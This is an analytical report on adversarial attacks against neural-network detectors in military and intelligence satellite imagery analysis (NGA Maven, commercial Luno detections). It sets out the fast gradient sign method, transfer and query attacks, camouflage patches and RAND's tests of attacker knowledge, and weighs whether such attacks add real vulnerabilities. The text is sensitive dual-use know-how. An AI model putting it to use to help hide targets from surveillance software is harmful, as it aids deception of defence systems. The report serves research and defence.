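# Robustness vulnerabilities of machine learning in intelligence imagery analysis

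## How neural networks are used in imagery analysis

In imagery analysis, intelligence specialists study pictures of the ground taken from satellites, aircraft and drones, and report what is there and what has changed. Geospatial intelligence (GEOINT) is the wider field that combines these pictures, called overhead imagery, with maps and other location data. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) is the lead agency for GEOINT in the United States. Over the past decade, NGA and the US armed forces have begun using neural networks to find objects such as aircraft and railcars in the images and to pick out the images that most deserve a person's attention.

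A neural network is a mathematical function with millions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Developers train it on images that people have labelled. A program measures how far the network's output is from the label, calculates how to change each weight slightly to reduce the error, makes those changes, and repeats the process many thousands of times. The finished network identifies aircraft by whatever pixel patterns went with the label "aircraft" in its training images, not by a rule that someone wrote, and a person might rely on quite different patterns.

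Armies have used nets, paint and dummy equipment to deceive overhead observers for as long as overhead cameras have existed, and those methods work on people. Neural networks may also let an opponent deceive the analysis in ways that would fail, or cost more, if only people looked at the images. Whether this works depends largely on where the network sits between the camera and the analyst.

### From the sensor to the report

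Suppose a government wants to know what is parked at a foreign airfield. A collection manager, who ranks competing requests for satellite time, schedules an image from an optical or radar sensor. Optical sensors include panchromatic ones, which produce a detailed image much like a black-and-white photograph, and multispectral ones, which record several bands of light and can produce colour. They need daylight and a clear sky to take pictures in visible light. Radar sensors form images from the echoes of radio pulses that the satellite or aircraft sends out, so they work by day or night and, as NGA notes in its capabilities guide, in almost any weather.

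Most radar images in this field come from synthetic aperture radar (SAR), in which a computer combines echoes received at many points along the flight path to make a small antenna's image as sharp as a much longer one's. A SAR image looks little like a photograph. Calm water and smooth tarmac appear black because they deflect the radar pulses away from the antenna, while metal corners appear white because they reflect the pulses straight back. A tank appears as a cluster of bright points beside a dark radar shadow, and recognising one takes training.

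The detail visible in an image depends on its ground sample distance, the width of ground that one pixel covers. At 0.3 m, a car 4.5 m long and 1.8 m wide fills about 15 by 6 pixels, enough to tell it from a lorry. At 3 m, the same car is a blur of one or two pixels.

Software then processes the raw data by correcting the image for camera angle and terrain, tying it to map coordinates, and cutting it into tiles small enough for a network to take in. The number of tiles is a large part of why agencies want automation. A square scene 13 km on a side, at 0.3 m per pixel, is about 43,000 pixels across and makes around 4,600 tiles of 640 by 640 pixels. A person who spent five seconds on each tile would need more than six hours for that one scene. NGA expects the volume of available geospatial data to triple over the next decade, with no prospect of a matching increase in analysts.

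Next the network runs over the tiles, and its output is used for triage, the sorting of images into those that a person needs to see soon, later or not at all. Rear Adm. Michael Baker, NGA's associate director for operations, said at a conference on 16 June 2026 that when an analyst takes down an image, "the first thing I've done is run computer vision through it", and that the computer already helps the analyst know which images to look at. In the workflow he described, the network processes an image before the analyst looks at it. In the remarks that MeriTalk, a trade news outlet, reported, he did not say whether analysts still open the images that the software ranks low.

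At the end of the chain, the analyst confirms or rejects the detections, adds what the software missed, works out what the objects mean and writes the report. According to Baker, NGA structures these observations and feeds them back into its AI systems. If nobody looks at an object, the next model has no correction to learn from.

A network's output most plainly determines what a person sees in triage, but it also does so earlier, when imagery is collected. NGA uses its analytics to send tip-offs and alerts to collection systems as well as to analysts, so a detection can cause a satellite to take a second, closer picture, and a missed object can mean that nobody orders one. The choice of where to search is also shifting to software. In July 2026, the agency asked companies for software that would monitor the whole globe for changes to its maps, because existing commercial tools typically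 require an analyst to mark out the areas of interest first (Vance, 2026, *NGA Launches CSO Seeking AI-Powered Global Foundation GEOINT Change Detection Solutions*). At the end of the process, NGA's ASPEN programme, a five-year modernisation of analysts' tools that began in May 2023, is meant to include automated reporting.

These uses expose analysts to different kinds of error. An analyst can delete a false detection in a couple of seconds, but has no prompt to look for an aircraft the network missed unless another sensor or a suspicious colleague raises the possibility.

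### Detectors, thresholds and scores

Imagery analysis mostly uses two kinds of neural network, classifiers and detectors. A classifier gives an image one label, so for an image tile showing an airfield it might output "airport". A detector finds individual objects and draws a labeled box around each one. For the same tile, it might output eleven boxes labeled "aircraft" and two labeled "fuel truck". Each box has a confidence score between 0 and 1, which is used to rank the detections. A score of 0.8 can be read as an 80 percent chance of being correct only if someone has checked that the scores match the detector's actual accuracy.

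Operators choose a confidence threshold, and the software discards every detection that scores below it. An aircraft with a score of 0.48 appears on the screen when the threshold is 0.4 but not when it is 0.5. At the 0.4 threshold, an opponent can hide the aircraft by lowering its score slightly, without making it resemble something else.

The choice of threshold trades missed targets against false alarms. Suppose 20 aircraft stand on the airfield and the detector draws 18 boxes at a threshold of 0.5, 15 of them on real aircraft. Its recall, the share of real targets that it finds, is 15 out of 20, or 75 percent. The five aircraft without a box are false negatives, and the three boxes without an aircraft are false alarms. Its precision, the share of boxes that are right, is 15 out of 18, or about 83 percent. If the operators lower the threshold to 0.2, the detector might draw 40 boxes and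 find 18 of the aircraft. Recall would rise to 90 percent, but the analyst would have 22 false alarms to clear.

False alarms matter most in broad searches for rare objects. Suppose ten of 10,000 tiles of countryside contain a missile launcher, and a detector flags nine of those ten and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest. The analyst receives about 109 flagged tiles, and only one in twelve contains a launcher. That many false alarms give operators a strong reason to raise the detection threshold, but each increase makes the detector more likely to miss a launcher with a low score.

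Researchers usually sum up a detector in one figure, mean average precision (mAP), which takes in all thresholds at once. To compute it they sort the detector's boxes for one class by score, from highest to lowest. A box counts as correct if it overlaps a real object of that class closely enough, commonly when the area the two boxes share is at least half the area they cover together. Take a scene with three aircraft and three boxes: the top box is correct, the next is wrong, the last is correct, and the third aircraft has no box at all. Precision is 1 out of 1 at the first correct box and 2 out of 3 at the second, and the aircraft without a box counts as zero. The average over the three aircraft, (1 + 0.67 + 0) / 3, is 0.56. If ships in the same test score 0.80, the mean over the two classes is 0.68. (Benchmarks differ in how they smooth the curve and in how much overlap they demand, so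 an mAP from one paper does not always compare with an mAP from another.)

An agency runs its detector at one confidence threshold and cares far more about some objects than others. Mean average precision (mAP) averages performance across thresholds and object classes, so a detector with a high mAP can still have poor recall for the one type of vehicle that matters.

### Maven

The Pentagon launched Project Maven in 2017 to automatically detect, tag and track objects and people in pictures and video from drones, aircraft and satellites. The name now covers two things that news coverage often confuses. NGA Maven is the computer-vision programme, whose models produce detections from imagery. NGA took over the geospatial part of the work in January 2023, according to its *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*. Maven Smart System, a software platform from the American company Palantir, combines detections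 with other intelligence on a map so that military staffs can pick targets and follow operations. NGA Maven's detections feed several such platforms.

Officials describe the benefit of neural networks mainly as speed. Defense Daily's *Maven Speeding Ability To Comb Through Imagery, NGA's Whitworth Says* reports that Vice Adm. Frank Whitworth, then the agency's director, said computer vision had helped analysts sort through 40 percent more imagery in a year. That figure measures throughput, so analysts could have missed either more targets or fewer. In MeriTalk's *NGA Expands Maven AI System in Year of AI, Whitworth Says*, he described the Army's hope that a unit could make a thousand good decisions an hour when choosing or dismissing targets. That is one decision every 3.6 seconds across the unit, which leaves little time to look at an image twice.

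Use of the Maven Smart System has spread quickly. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reported that every US combatant command was using it by March 2026. Harper's *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026) quoted a senior Pentagon official who put the number of users at about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September, after the start of the war with Iran. The Pentagon's chief AI officer said at the same event that Maven had helped the military strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. Both men were promoting the system, and the user count covers much more than imagery work. Executive Gov's *Cameron Stanley* (2026) lists logistics, force readiness and budgeting among the newer uses. Still, many of those users probably see a detection as a symbol on a map rather than in the image it came from.

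In a memo on 9 March 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the armed forces to make Maven Smart System a permanent budget programme by the end of September and transferred its administration and oversight from NGA to the Pentagon's AI office. The memo appears in DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026). CJADC2 is the plan to connect all the military's sensors, weapons and commanders. Katrina Manson, a journalist who has written a book on Maven, told the outlet that the memo as worded changed nothing for NGA's own Maven, but that this needed checking.

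NATO bought Maven Smart System for its military headquarters in Europe in March 2025 and declared it fully technically capable on 22 June 2026, according to The Vanguard USA's *Palantir says NATO battlefield AI has no kill switch* (2026). Poland has since signed its own contract, according to a 30 November report, *Poland picks Palantir's Maven to power military decision-making with AI* (Adamowski, 2026). Germany and France have not adopted the system for their own forces, and TVN24's *Obawy o system NATO. Producent zapewnia*, a Polish report that draws on Reuters, connects this with worries about dependence on an American firm. A contract for the platform does not show which imagery models a buyer runs on it, or whether its analysts use those models to sort images.

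### Detections bought from companies

NGA also buys ready-made detections. Its Luno A and Luno B contracts, which NGA says have a combined ceiling of $490 million, pay for unclassified analysis of commercial imagery. Defense Daily's *Vast Majority Of Luno Contracts Use Artificial Intelligence, NGA’s Commercial Chief Says* reports that, according to the agency's commercial chief, 85 to 90 percent of Luno awards use computer vision, machine learning or some other form of AI.

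Under one such order, the satellite company Maxar agreed to supply automated detections of aircraft, ships, ground vehicles and railcars at many specified sites, so that NGA can count the objects and notice anomalies (Maxar, 2025). *AI-powered object detection technology to be provided to NGA by Maxar* (Taylor, 2025) explained that the images come from satellites operated by Maxar and its partner Satellogic, that processing is automatic from collection to delivery, and that results are due within hours. BlackSky, another satellite operator, won a similar order worth $24.4 million, which NGA announced in July 2025 (NGA, 2025). A third operator, Planet, looks for ships that transfer cargo to one another at sea or belong to the "dark" fleet, whose vessels try to avoid tracking. *NGA Awards Planet $22M Luno B Option For Maritime Domain Awareness* (Defense Daily, 2026) reported that this work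 had been extended.

*NGA Widens Commercial Access to Satellite Data, AI Analytics* (Jamison, 2026) cites the agency's deputy director, Brett Markham, as saying that private firms now drive most advances in computer vision, which gives the agency a practical reason to buy from them. Under this arrangement, the image, the model and the detection can all originate outside the agency, and NGA says the results of Luno A go directly into analysts' working systems.

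### What outsiders can examine

The operational models, their training images and their test results are mostly secret. NGA lists better accuracy among Maven's achievements, "to meet or exceed human detection, classification, and tracking performance", but it gives no figures, test images or conditions, and the wording could describe either a goal or a result. The agency has a pilot scheme for accrediting models. When DefenseScoop asked about the handover of Maven Smart System, a Pentagon official declined to comment, citing operations security. Publishing a detector's weaknesses would help adversaries evade it, but the secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking the claims.

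Public research therefore relies on stand-ins. A university group takes a detector whose design is public, trains it on an open collection of overhead images, and attacks that. Six collections recur in this work:

- xView (2018), from NGA and the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, has about a million boxed objects in 60 classes, in satellite images at 0.3 m.
- Functional Map of the World, or fMoW, from the intelligence community's research agency IARPA, has over a million satellite images for classifying the use of buildings and land, such as "airport" or "hospital".
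- Cars Overhead With Context (2016), from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, marks some 32,000 cars in aerial images at 0.15 m.
- RarePlanes (2020) combines real satellite images of about 14,700 aircraft with a much larger set of computer-generated ones.
- SpaceNet, a series of public challenges that began in 2016, supplies satellite images with outlines of buildings and roads, and in a later round radar images of Rotterdam.
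- MSTAR, a US military collection from the 1990s, has SAR images of tanks and other vehicles at a resolution of about 0.3 m.

American defence and intelligence bodies contributed to most of these datasets, including RarePlanes and SpaceNet, which came partly from In-Q-Tel, the investment firm that serves the intelligence agencies. The datasets' objects and sensors are therefore fairly close to those that matter in practice, and a test on xView is better evidence about airfield monitoring than a test on everyday photographs. But how a network fails depends on its weights and training images as well as on the objects it is meant to detect. A successful attack on a stand-in model shows that a network of that design, trained on that dataset, can be fooled. Applying the result to a model inside NGA requires further argument, and the agency has published little that would support one.

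## What it means for a network to add a vulnerability

A network adds a vulnerability when it creates a new way to deceive the whole analysis process or makes an existing way easier. Most of a detector's mistakes are no use to an opponent. A detector that monitors an airfield makes an error if it misses one grey aircraft on a hazy morning, but it has a weakness if it misses half the aircraft parked on snow, week after week. The weakness becomes exploitable once an opponent can learn about it and act on it, for instance by parking its newest bombers on a snow-covered apron. But analysts may also struggle to see pale aircraft on snow, and if they would have missed the same bombers without any software, the network has not added a vulnerability.

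*Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Spring and colleagues, 2023) defines a vulnerability as any set of conditions that lets someone break a security policy, written or unwritten. An imagery agency might have an unwritten policy that every missile launcher at a watched site must be reported. The paper also distinguishes an AI model, meaning the trained numbers alone, from an AI system, which includes the sensors, software and hardware around it. Researchers usually attack models, but the agency's policy is broken only if the system, and the analysts who use it, let a launcher go unreported.

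The same report, from a workshop of security specialists, AI researchers, lawyers and officials, describes "deep uncertainty" about what counts as a vulnerability in an AI system. Sunglasses make it harder for face-recognition software to identify someone, but wearing them is hardly an attack. They also make it harder for a guard to recognise a face, so an agency that replaces the guard with a camera may not have added a vulnerability.

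### The comparison with people alone

To judge whether a network adds a vulnerability, a fair comparison is with the same sensors and analysts, working the same hours without the network, rather than with an imaginary team that studies every image closely. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a study from the American research organisation RAND, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022) assume that people can look at only a small share of the incoming data. In their scenario, analysts review only the objects that the AI detects.

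A hypothetical example shows why the baseline matters. Suppose 1,000 images arrive each day, ten of them contain a missile launcher, and the analysts have time to open 100. Assume they recognise every launcher they look at. If they choose images at random, each launcher has a one in ten chance of being found. If a network ranks the images instead, suppose nine of the ten launchers are among the 100 that the analysts open.

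The opponent responds by covering all ten launchers with a pattern that lowers the network's scores for images of them. If the pattern works every time, those images fall to the bottom of the ranking and the analysts find no launchers. The launchers are then safer than if the analysts had worked without the network, so the network has added a vulnerability. If the pattern works less reliably and the analysts still find three of the ten, the opponent has cancelled much of the network's benefit, but its launchers are still in more danger than before the agency bought the software.

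How much vulnerability a network adds therefore depends on the place as well as the model. At an airfield where analysts used to open every image, they would almost certainly have noticed a launcher, so an attack on a detector that has taken over their work could do serious damage. The same attack would do much less damage in a stretch of desert that nobody had time to search before.

### Five conditions

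The argument that networks add vulnerabilities depends on five conditions, and an attack has to meet all of them:

1. Some inputs fool the model but would not fool an analyst.
2. An opponent can find those inputs with the knowledge it has or can get.
3. The inputs still work after they have passed through the sensor and the image processing.
4. They are cheaper or more effective than ordinary concealment.
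5. The model's error survives the rest of the workflow and affects the report.

Evidence against any one condition defeats the argument for a particular attack in a particular use, but other attacks may still be possible. If printed patterns are too small for a satellite to resolve, for example, an opponent might still alter the image files.

The requirement that analysts see through the deception is narrower than the usual definition of an attack. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams et al., 2018) defines an adversarial example as any input that an attacker has designed to make a model err, which includes disguises that also fool people. The requirement would not be met if trained analysts, shown the altered images, missed the same targets about as often as the model did. The analysts would need to work at their normal speed because, as Gilmer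 et al. note, some alterations meant for models can also fool people who are short of time.

An opponent's knowledge matters because someone who has a model's weights can calculate which changes to an image will lower a score, but few opponents will have them. *Attacking Artificial Intelligence* (Comiter, 2019), a policy paper from Harvard's Belfer Center, lists ways to get the weights or something close: capture a drone with the model on board, hack the computers that store it, or steal the training images. Military datasets are expensive to make, so different branches share them, and a single theft could help an opponent attack many models. In an experiment on everyday photographs, Zhang and colleagues found that attacks made without any of this information still worked, though somewhat less well. The condition would fail if skilled attackers, given only what an opponent could plausibly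 obtain, did no better than they would with an unoptimised pattern.

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has planned tests of military AI on a ground vehicle and a drone. According to its *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), a red team of specialists who play the attacker will receive different amounts of information about the system so that testers can measure how much each level of access helps the attack.

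Unless the opponent breaks into the agency's computers, it has to deliver its pattern to the camera through haze, in whatever light there is, and from an angle it does not choose. At 0.3 m per pixel, a panel 3 m wide fills only 10 by 10 pixels, and detail smaller than a pixel is lost. Zhang and colleagues' patches defeated detectors in digital tests but stopped working on a real vehicle once the drone carrying the camera rose above about 100 feet. Testers would refute the delivery condition for a given sensor by photographing the pattern at the sensor's working distance and finding that recall was no lower than with a plain panel of the same size.

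Gilmer and colleagues put most weight on the effort an attack takes. Researchers have shown that carefully designed marks on a stop sign can make vision software misread it, but Gilmer and colleagues point out that an attacker could knock the sign over, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works from any angle. The equivalent for an aircraft is a hangar or a tarpaulin, which hides it from both the model and the analyst. *Texture- and Shape-based Adversarial Attacks for Overhead Image Vehicle Detection* (2024) found that unrestricted camouflage textures were highly effective against vehicle detectors, while textures practical enough to apply worked less well. Changing the vehicle's shape as well could recover most of the lost effectiveness, but would take more work.

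Attackers in a neighbouring field also seem to favour simple methods. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), which concerns software that detects intruders on computer networks, cites earlier researchers who found no concrete evidence that a real intruder had ever evaded detection by using a model's gradients, the calculations that show which changes would lower its score. Intelligence services do not publish their methods, so the lack of known cases is weaker evidence about them.

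A proper test of cost would count materials, labour and lost time on both sides. A tarpaulin is cheap, but an aircraft covered by one cannot take off until someone removes it. The condition fails if ordinary concealment hides as many targets for the same money or less.

Finally, a missed aircraft matters only if nothing else finds it. A radar satellite might detect it, its crew's radio transmissions might reveal it, or an analyst might find it suspicious that the apron has looked empty all week. Zhang and colleagues point out that a printed pattern made for an optical detector would not work against a radar detector. The strongest evidence against this condition would come from running the complete workflow with and without the network on scenes with attacked targets, and finding that the final reports missed no more targets with the network.

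### Hard cases

Comiter introduces the subject with the inflatable tanks that the Allies displayed in 1944, across the English Channel from the Pas de Calais. German interpreters of aerial photographs took them for part of an invasion force. A modern detection network might well count the inflatables as tanks too, but it would add no vulnerability, because people made the same mistake.

A network adds a vulnerability if it can be fooled by a cruder decoy than a person can. Comiter argues that fooling a person took a balloon that looked like a tank, whereas a model, which has no concept of a tank, may be fooled by a few well-chosen marks. If a model counted outlines painted on tarmac as tanks, and the agency passed on the counts without anyone looking at the images, an opponent could fake an armoured division for the cost of the paint.

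A pattern can also hide a target from the model while making the target more conspicuous. Van Etten (2022), in *The Weaknesses of Adversarial Camouflage in Overhead Imagery*, tested this at IQT Labs, part of In-Q-Tel. He optimised 24 patches to hide cars, vans, lorries and buses, and added them digitally to drone images. He then trained a second detector to find the patches. He measured performance by F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines precision with recall.

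The vehicle detector scored 0.55 without patches. Its average fell to 0.38 with them, but the patch detector averaged 0.68, so the patches were about 24 percent easier to find than unpatched vehicles. An opponent who used a patch would therefore often have helped an agency that ran both detectors.

Two black-and-white patches did much better, cutting the vehicle score to 0.25 and 0.38, while the patch detector scored only 0.13 and 0.12 on them. Van Etten suspected that they differed too much from the ten patches he had used to train the detector. The defence therefore seems to depend on training the detector on similar patches.

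Van Etten did not test human analysts. A person who opened the image would probably notice a garish square on the roof of a lorry. Such a pattern is therefore a bad choice for an opponent if people look at every image, but the opponent can use it if the network decides which images people open.

In the last case, the model misses a target in an image that nobody would have opened. Compared with people working alone, the network adds no vulnerability, because the target would have gone unseen either way. If the opponent needed a pattern to make the model miss the target, hiding it now takes more effort than it did before the network was used.

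A network's misses can do new harm even in areas that nobody examined before. The agency's records would once have shown that such an area was unexamined, but now they may show that the software searched it and found nothing. A commander who reads "no launchers detected" as "no launchers there" may then send a convoy down a road that he would otherwise have asked someone to check. If an opponent can cause such misses on purpose, the network has added a vulnerability.

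### The case for alarm and the case against

Comiter argues that the danger comes from how networks learn. A training set contains a finite number of images, but an attacker can try an unlimited number of changes to them, and there is no programming mistake to fix. He also expects the attacks to be hard to notice, because a careful opponent would save them for critical moments. Van Etten writes that relying on computer vision "opens up significant vulnerabilities", although most of his own patches revealed the vehicles they were supposed to hide.

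Comiter answers the objection that such attacks need rare skills by pointing to deepfakes. The technique for making fake videos was at least as complicated, yet an app reduced it to a few clicks and amateurs were soon using it in large numbers. This is a good answer for the computing, since an app could work out a pattern, but someone would still have to paint the pattern large enough for a satellite to resolve.

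Zhang and colleagues conclude that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to the US military than academic research implies, because the attacks require a lot of knowledge about the target model, are hard to carry out physically, and are often less effective and more expensive than simpler methods. Their argument about radar imagery is close to the test proposed here. They argue that an opponent with a suitable radio transmitter could hide objects from both software and people, and so would have no reason to use a signal that fools only the software. Gilmer and colleagues make a similar point about a guarded checkpoint, where an intruder would prefer a disguise that fooled the guard as well as the camera. Both arguments are weaker if fooling people as well as software costs much more and people rarely look.

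The RAND study is also narrower than its headline. It covers hiding but not decoys, because of limited time and resources and its sponsor's preference. It also leaves out altered image files, on the reasoning that altering them requires a cyberattack and an intruder with that access could do more destructive things. But a spy might still prefer to alter a few pixels, because that is less likely to start an investigation than wrecking a server.

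Zhang and colleagues make the stronger case on vehicles under printed patterns, because they tested patterns outdoors by flying a camera over them, whereas Comiter relied largely on examples such as stop signs. They provide little evidence either way on decoys and altered files. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has since taken a more cautious view than either side. In a briefing to prospective contractors, it described the operational security risks of AI on the battlefield as unknown (DARPA, 2025). On its SABER programme page, it adds that nobody has practically demonstrated the "theoretical" attacks in operational settings (DARPA's quotation marks).

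### The comparison with wartime radar

Zhang and colleagues do not claim that military AI will be impossible to fool. They compare it to radio and radar in the Second World War, when each side kept finding ways to defeat the other's devices and both went on using them. The lesson they draw from Alfred Price's history of the period is that speed decided who gained: speed in recognising that the enemy had defeated a device, in withdrawing it, and in issuing a replacement. (Comiter uses the same history for a different purpose, to argue that the United States should develop attacks on enemy AI as a modern form of radar jamming.)

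The comparison suggests that vulnerabilities in AI can be repaired quickly. Zhang and colleagues estimate that developing a software fix or new tactics would take days to weeks and that installing an update would take hours. They write that once the defender has found an adversarial pattern, updating the model against it is often trivial, so an attack may work only once.

Musser and colleagues are less confident about retraining, which can be expensive or infeasible and can make a model worse on ordinary images. Gilmer and colleagues explain that a defender can train against examples of a fixed attack method, but has no fixed method to train against if the opponent designs each new pattern around the updated model. Comiter can therefore be right that the general weakness can't be patched, even if RAND is right that a single pattern can be.

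The larger difficulty is discovering an attack. Jamming is usually obvious because it fills the operator's screen with noise. A successful attack on a detector can produce an image with no boxes on it, which is the same output the detector would give for an empty field. Zhang and colleagues call the time needed to detect an attack "highly variable", dependent on luck, statistical alerts and how often people make spot checks. They concede that the defender is at a disadvantage against attacks that cause missed targets.

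Suppose analysts check a random 1 percent of the images that the network marks as empty, and a hidden launcher appears in one such image a day. Even if the analysts always recognise the launcher, they will take 100 days on average to find it, with a 74 percent chance of missing it for the whole first month. Cutting the repair time from two weeks to one would barely shorten the time the opponent has an advantage. Checking 5 percent of the images would cut the average wait to 20 days. If the opponent hides the launcher for only three days, as Comiter's careful attacker might, the 1 percent check has about a 3 percent chance of catching it.

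The comparison with radar is stronger for decoys. Many false detections annoy analysts immediately and, as Zhang and colleagues note, also give the defender examples for retraining the model. If the attack hides a launcher instead, the defender may not know there is anything to repair until the launcher fires.

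## Adversarial examples and black-box attacks

To make a typical digital adversarial example, an attacker uses optimisation to find a faint pattern and adds it to an image file. The classifier's label might change from "airport" to "beach", but the picture looks the same to an analyst. Research on these attacks is relevant to the first two conditions for an added vulnerability, which are that some inputs fool the model but not an analyst, and that an opponent can find those inputs with the knowledge it has or can get.

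### How a gradient attack works

An attacker can alter an image using nearly the same calculation that developers use to adjust a model's weights during training. The attacker keeps the weights fixed, calculates how the error would change if each pixel became slightly brighter, and adjusts the pixels to increase the error. These rates of change, one for each pixel, make up the gradient.

The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy published in 2014, does this in a single step:

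x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

In the formula, x is the original image, a list of pixel values between 0 (black) and 1 (white), and y is its correct label. L is the loss, the measure of error that developers reduce during training, and ∇ₓL is its gradient with respect to the pixels. The sign function reduces each entry of the gradient to its sign, +1 or −1. The attacker chooses ε, the largest permitted change to a pixel, and moves every pixel by that amount in the direction that raises the loss.

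A simple linear model shows why small changes to an image can be enough to fool a classifier. Suppose the model checks a tile of 100 by 100 pixels for an aircraft by multiplying each of the 10,000 pixel values by a weight and adding the results to get a score s. It converts s into a probability with the formula 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), so a score of +1 means a 73 percent chance of an aircraft. To hide the aircraft, the attacker darkens the pixels with positive weights and brightens those with negative weights. If the mean absolute weight is 0.01 and each pixel changes by 0.02, the score falls by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 2.0, from +1 to −1, and the model's probability falls from 73 percent to 27 percent. A change of 0.02 is about five of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image file, which few people would notice.

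Random noise of the same strength as an adversarial change would barely affect the score, because most of its effects would cancel out. If every weight had a magnitude of 0.01, random noise would typically move the score by about 0.02, a hundredth of what the attacker achieves. A network can therefore work reliably despite sensor noise for years and still fail on a pattern designed to defeat it.

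The result depends on how many pixels the attacker controls. A car at 0.3 m per pixel covers only about 90 pixels, and changing each by 0.02 would move this model's score by 0.018. A real detector gives more weight to pixels on and around the object, so controlling only the car's pixels would be less of a handicap. Even so, someone who can edit the image file has a large advantage over someone who can only paint the car.

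Real networks are not linear, so the gradient changes as the image does. Attackers therefore usually take many small steps, recalculate the gradient after each one, and clip the total change to ε. In *GeoThreat*, Fu, Bai and colleagues (2026) took 300 steps of 1/255 of the brightness range and kept every pixel within 16/255 of its original value, a limit about three times the change in the linear example.

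### Why such inputs exist

Goodfellow and his co-authors attributed adversarial examples to the largely linear operations of neural networks. When such a network has thousands of inputs, many tiny changes to them add up to a large change in the output.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) looked for the cause of adversarial examples in the training data. Training strengthens a network's response to any pattern that goes with the right label, including textures too faint for a person to see. To test this, they added faint patterns to photographs until a network mistook dogs for cats, for example. They then labelled the photographs with the network's wrong answers and trained a new network on them. To a person the training set looked mislabelled, yet the new network classified a good share of ordinary photographs correctly, so the faint patterns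 must have carried real information about the classes. A detector trained on one satellite's images might similarly depend on slight edge effects that the image processing leaves around metal.

Another explanation, close to Comiter's argument about finite training sets, is that training determines the network's behaviour only near the training images, and the attacker can search everywhere else. All three explanations could be partly right, but they have different implications for whether secrecy protects a network. If the cause lies in the data, two networks trained on similar images should learn similar fragile patterns, and an attack built on one should often work on the other. If attacks exploit accidents in one network's weights, they should rarely work on other networks, and keeping the weights secret would be a good defence.

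### Early attacks on overhead classifiers

Researchers had carried these methods over to satellite images by 2018. Bai, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *On the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Transfer Learning in Remote Sensing*, credit Czaja and colleagues with an early demonstration, which used the images' metadata to simulate in software how an attack on the ground would appear from above. Later groups found that standard white-box attacks worked on classifiers of both optical and radar images. In 2022 Xu and Ghamisi released a benchmark of ready-made adversarial images, which they had designed to fool overhead classifiers and segmentation models without access to them. (A segmentation model labels every pixel, for example as vehicle, road or building.)

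This work established that adversarial examples exist for overhead classifiers, at least in image files. Most of it involved labels for whole scenes, such as "beach" or "harbour", so it is weaker evidence about detectors that search for vehicles. Researchers also usually treat a small ε as proof that people would not be fooled, rather than showing the altered images to analysts. That assumption is reasonable for faint patterns such as those of Bai and colleagues, who had to amplify theirs tenfold to make them visible in print. The first condition is therefore probably met for digital attacks, although a test with working analysts would be stronger evidence.

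### Attacks without the model

The fast gradient sign method needs the target's weights. An attacker without them can either query the target or build a substitute.

In a query attack, the attacker submits an image, notes the score, changes something and submits the image again. For the linear model, 10,001 queries would reveal every weight, with one query for the original image and one for each pixel. Practical methods need fewer queries, but the attacker must still see the detector's outputs, and outsiders cannot see those of a classified detector. An opponent could park a decoy and watch for signs that the agency had noticed, but each satellite pass would yield at most one ambiguous result. At one result a day, collecting 10,000 would take about 27 years. Company-run detectors are more exposed. If a vendor sells similar aircraft counts to other customers, a front company might buy some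 and compare them with what it knows was on the ground.

The other method relies on transfer, in which an attack built on one model also works on a different one. The attacker trains or downloads a substitute model, computes a white-box attack on it, and uses the result against the real target. Some versions train the substitute on the target's outputs, so they need queries too. Otherwise, transfer requires no contact with the target, which makes it the much more plausible method against a classified system. But without that contact, the attacker cannot test the attack on the target first. An opponent that wants to hide a particular launcher on a particular day has to rely on an average success rate measured on other models, and may not find out whether the pattern worked.

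### RAND's test of what knowledge is worth

Zhang and colleagues measured how much less effective attacks become as the attacker knows less about the target model. They used CIFAR-10, a set of about 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, each showing one object from ten classes such as cars, ships and dogs. Their target was a small convolutional network, which detects local patterns by sliding filters across the image. It labelled 73 percent of unaltered images correctly.

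They then attacked the target with the fast gradient sign method under five assumptions about the attacker, using 10,000 images that the target had not been trained on. The attacker could change every pixel. An attacker without the target's weights had to train a substitute model, and it guessed wrongly about any part of the design it did not know. The architecture is the network's design, such as the number and size of its layers.

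| What the attacker has | Fall in accuracy (percentage points) | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|
| The complete model with its weights (white-box) | 65 | 8% |
| Training data and architecture | 63 | 10% |
| Training data only | 57 | 16% |
| Architecture only | 58 | 15% |
| None of these (black-box) | 55 | 18% |

An attacker with no inside knowledge of the model did nearly as much damage as one with a perfect copy. The first cut accuracy by 55 percentage points, to 18 percent, and the second cut it by 65 points, to 8 percent. Random guessing among the ten classes would score 10 percent, so the model was almost as useless after the first attack as after the second. Zhang and colleagues say that either result would be enough to disrupt operations.

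Zhang and colleagues nevertheless advise the Pentagon to keep model details from opponents, with priority for the weights and the training data. Their results give this advice little support. If the attacker already has the training data and architecture, hiding the weights saves only two points. Hiding the training data as well saves another five, and hiding the architecture instead saves another six. There is therefore no sign that the data deserve more protection than the architecture. In an endnote, they acknowledge that revealing these details gave only minor advantages and that the military should weigh the cost of protecting them.

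Secrecy may protect a model better in practice than it did in this experiment, because the substitute models were probably unusually similar to the target. The black-box attacker's data also seem to have come from CIFAR-10, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that the dataset is so uniform that the attacker could train a model very like the defender's. When they repeated the black-box attack with heavily blurred training images, to imitate an attacker with a different sensor, the target's accuracy rose by only two points, to 20 percent.

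The two designs may also have been similar. The study describes the target as having 64 hidden layers and the wrongly guessed substitute as having 32, but an endnote calls the target a three-layer network. If 64 and 32 are the numbers of filters rather than layers, the substitute was a narrower version of the target.

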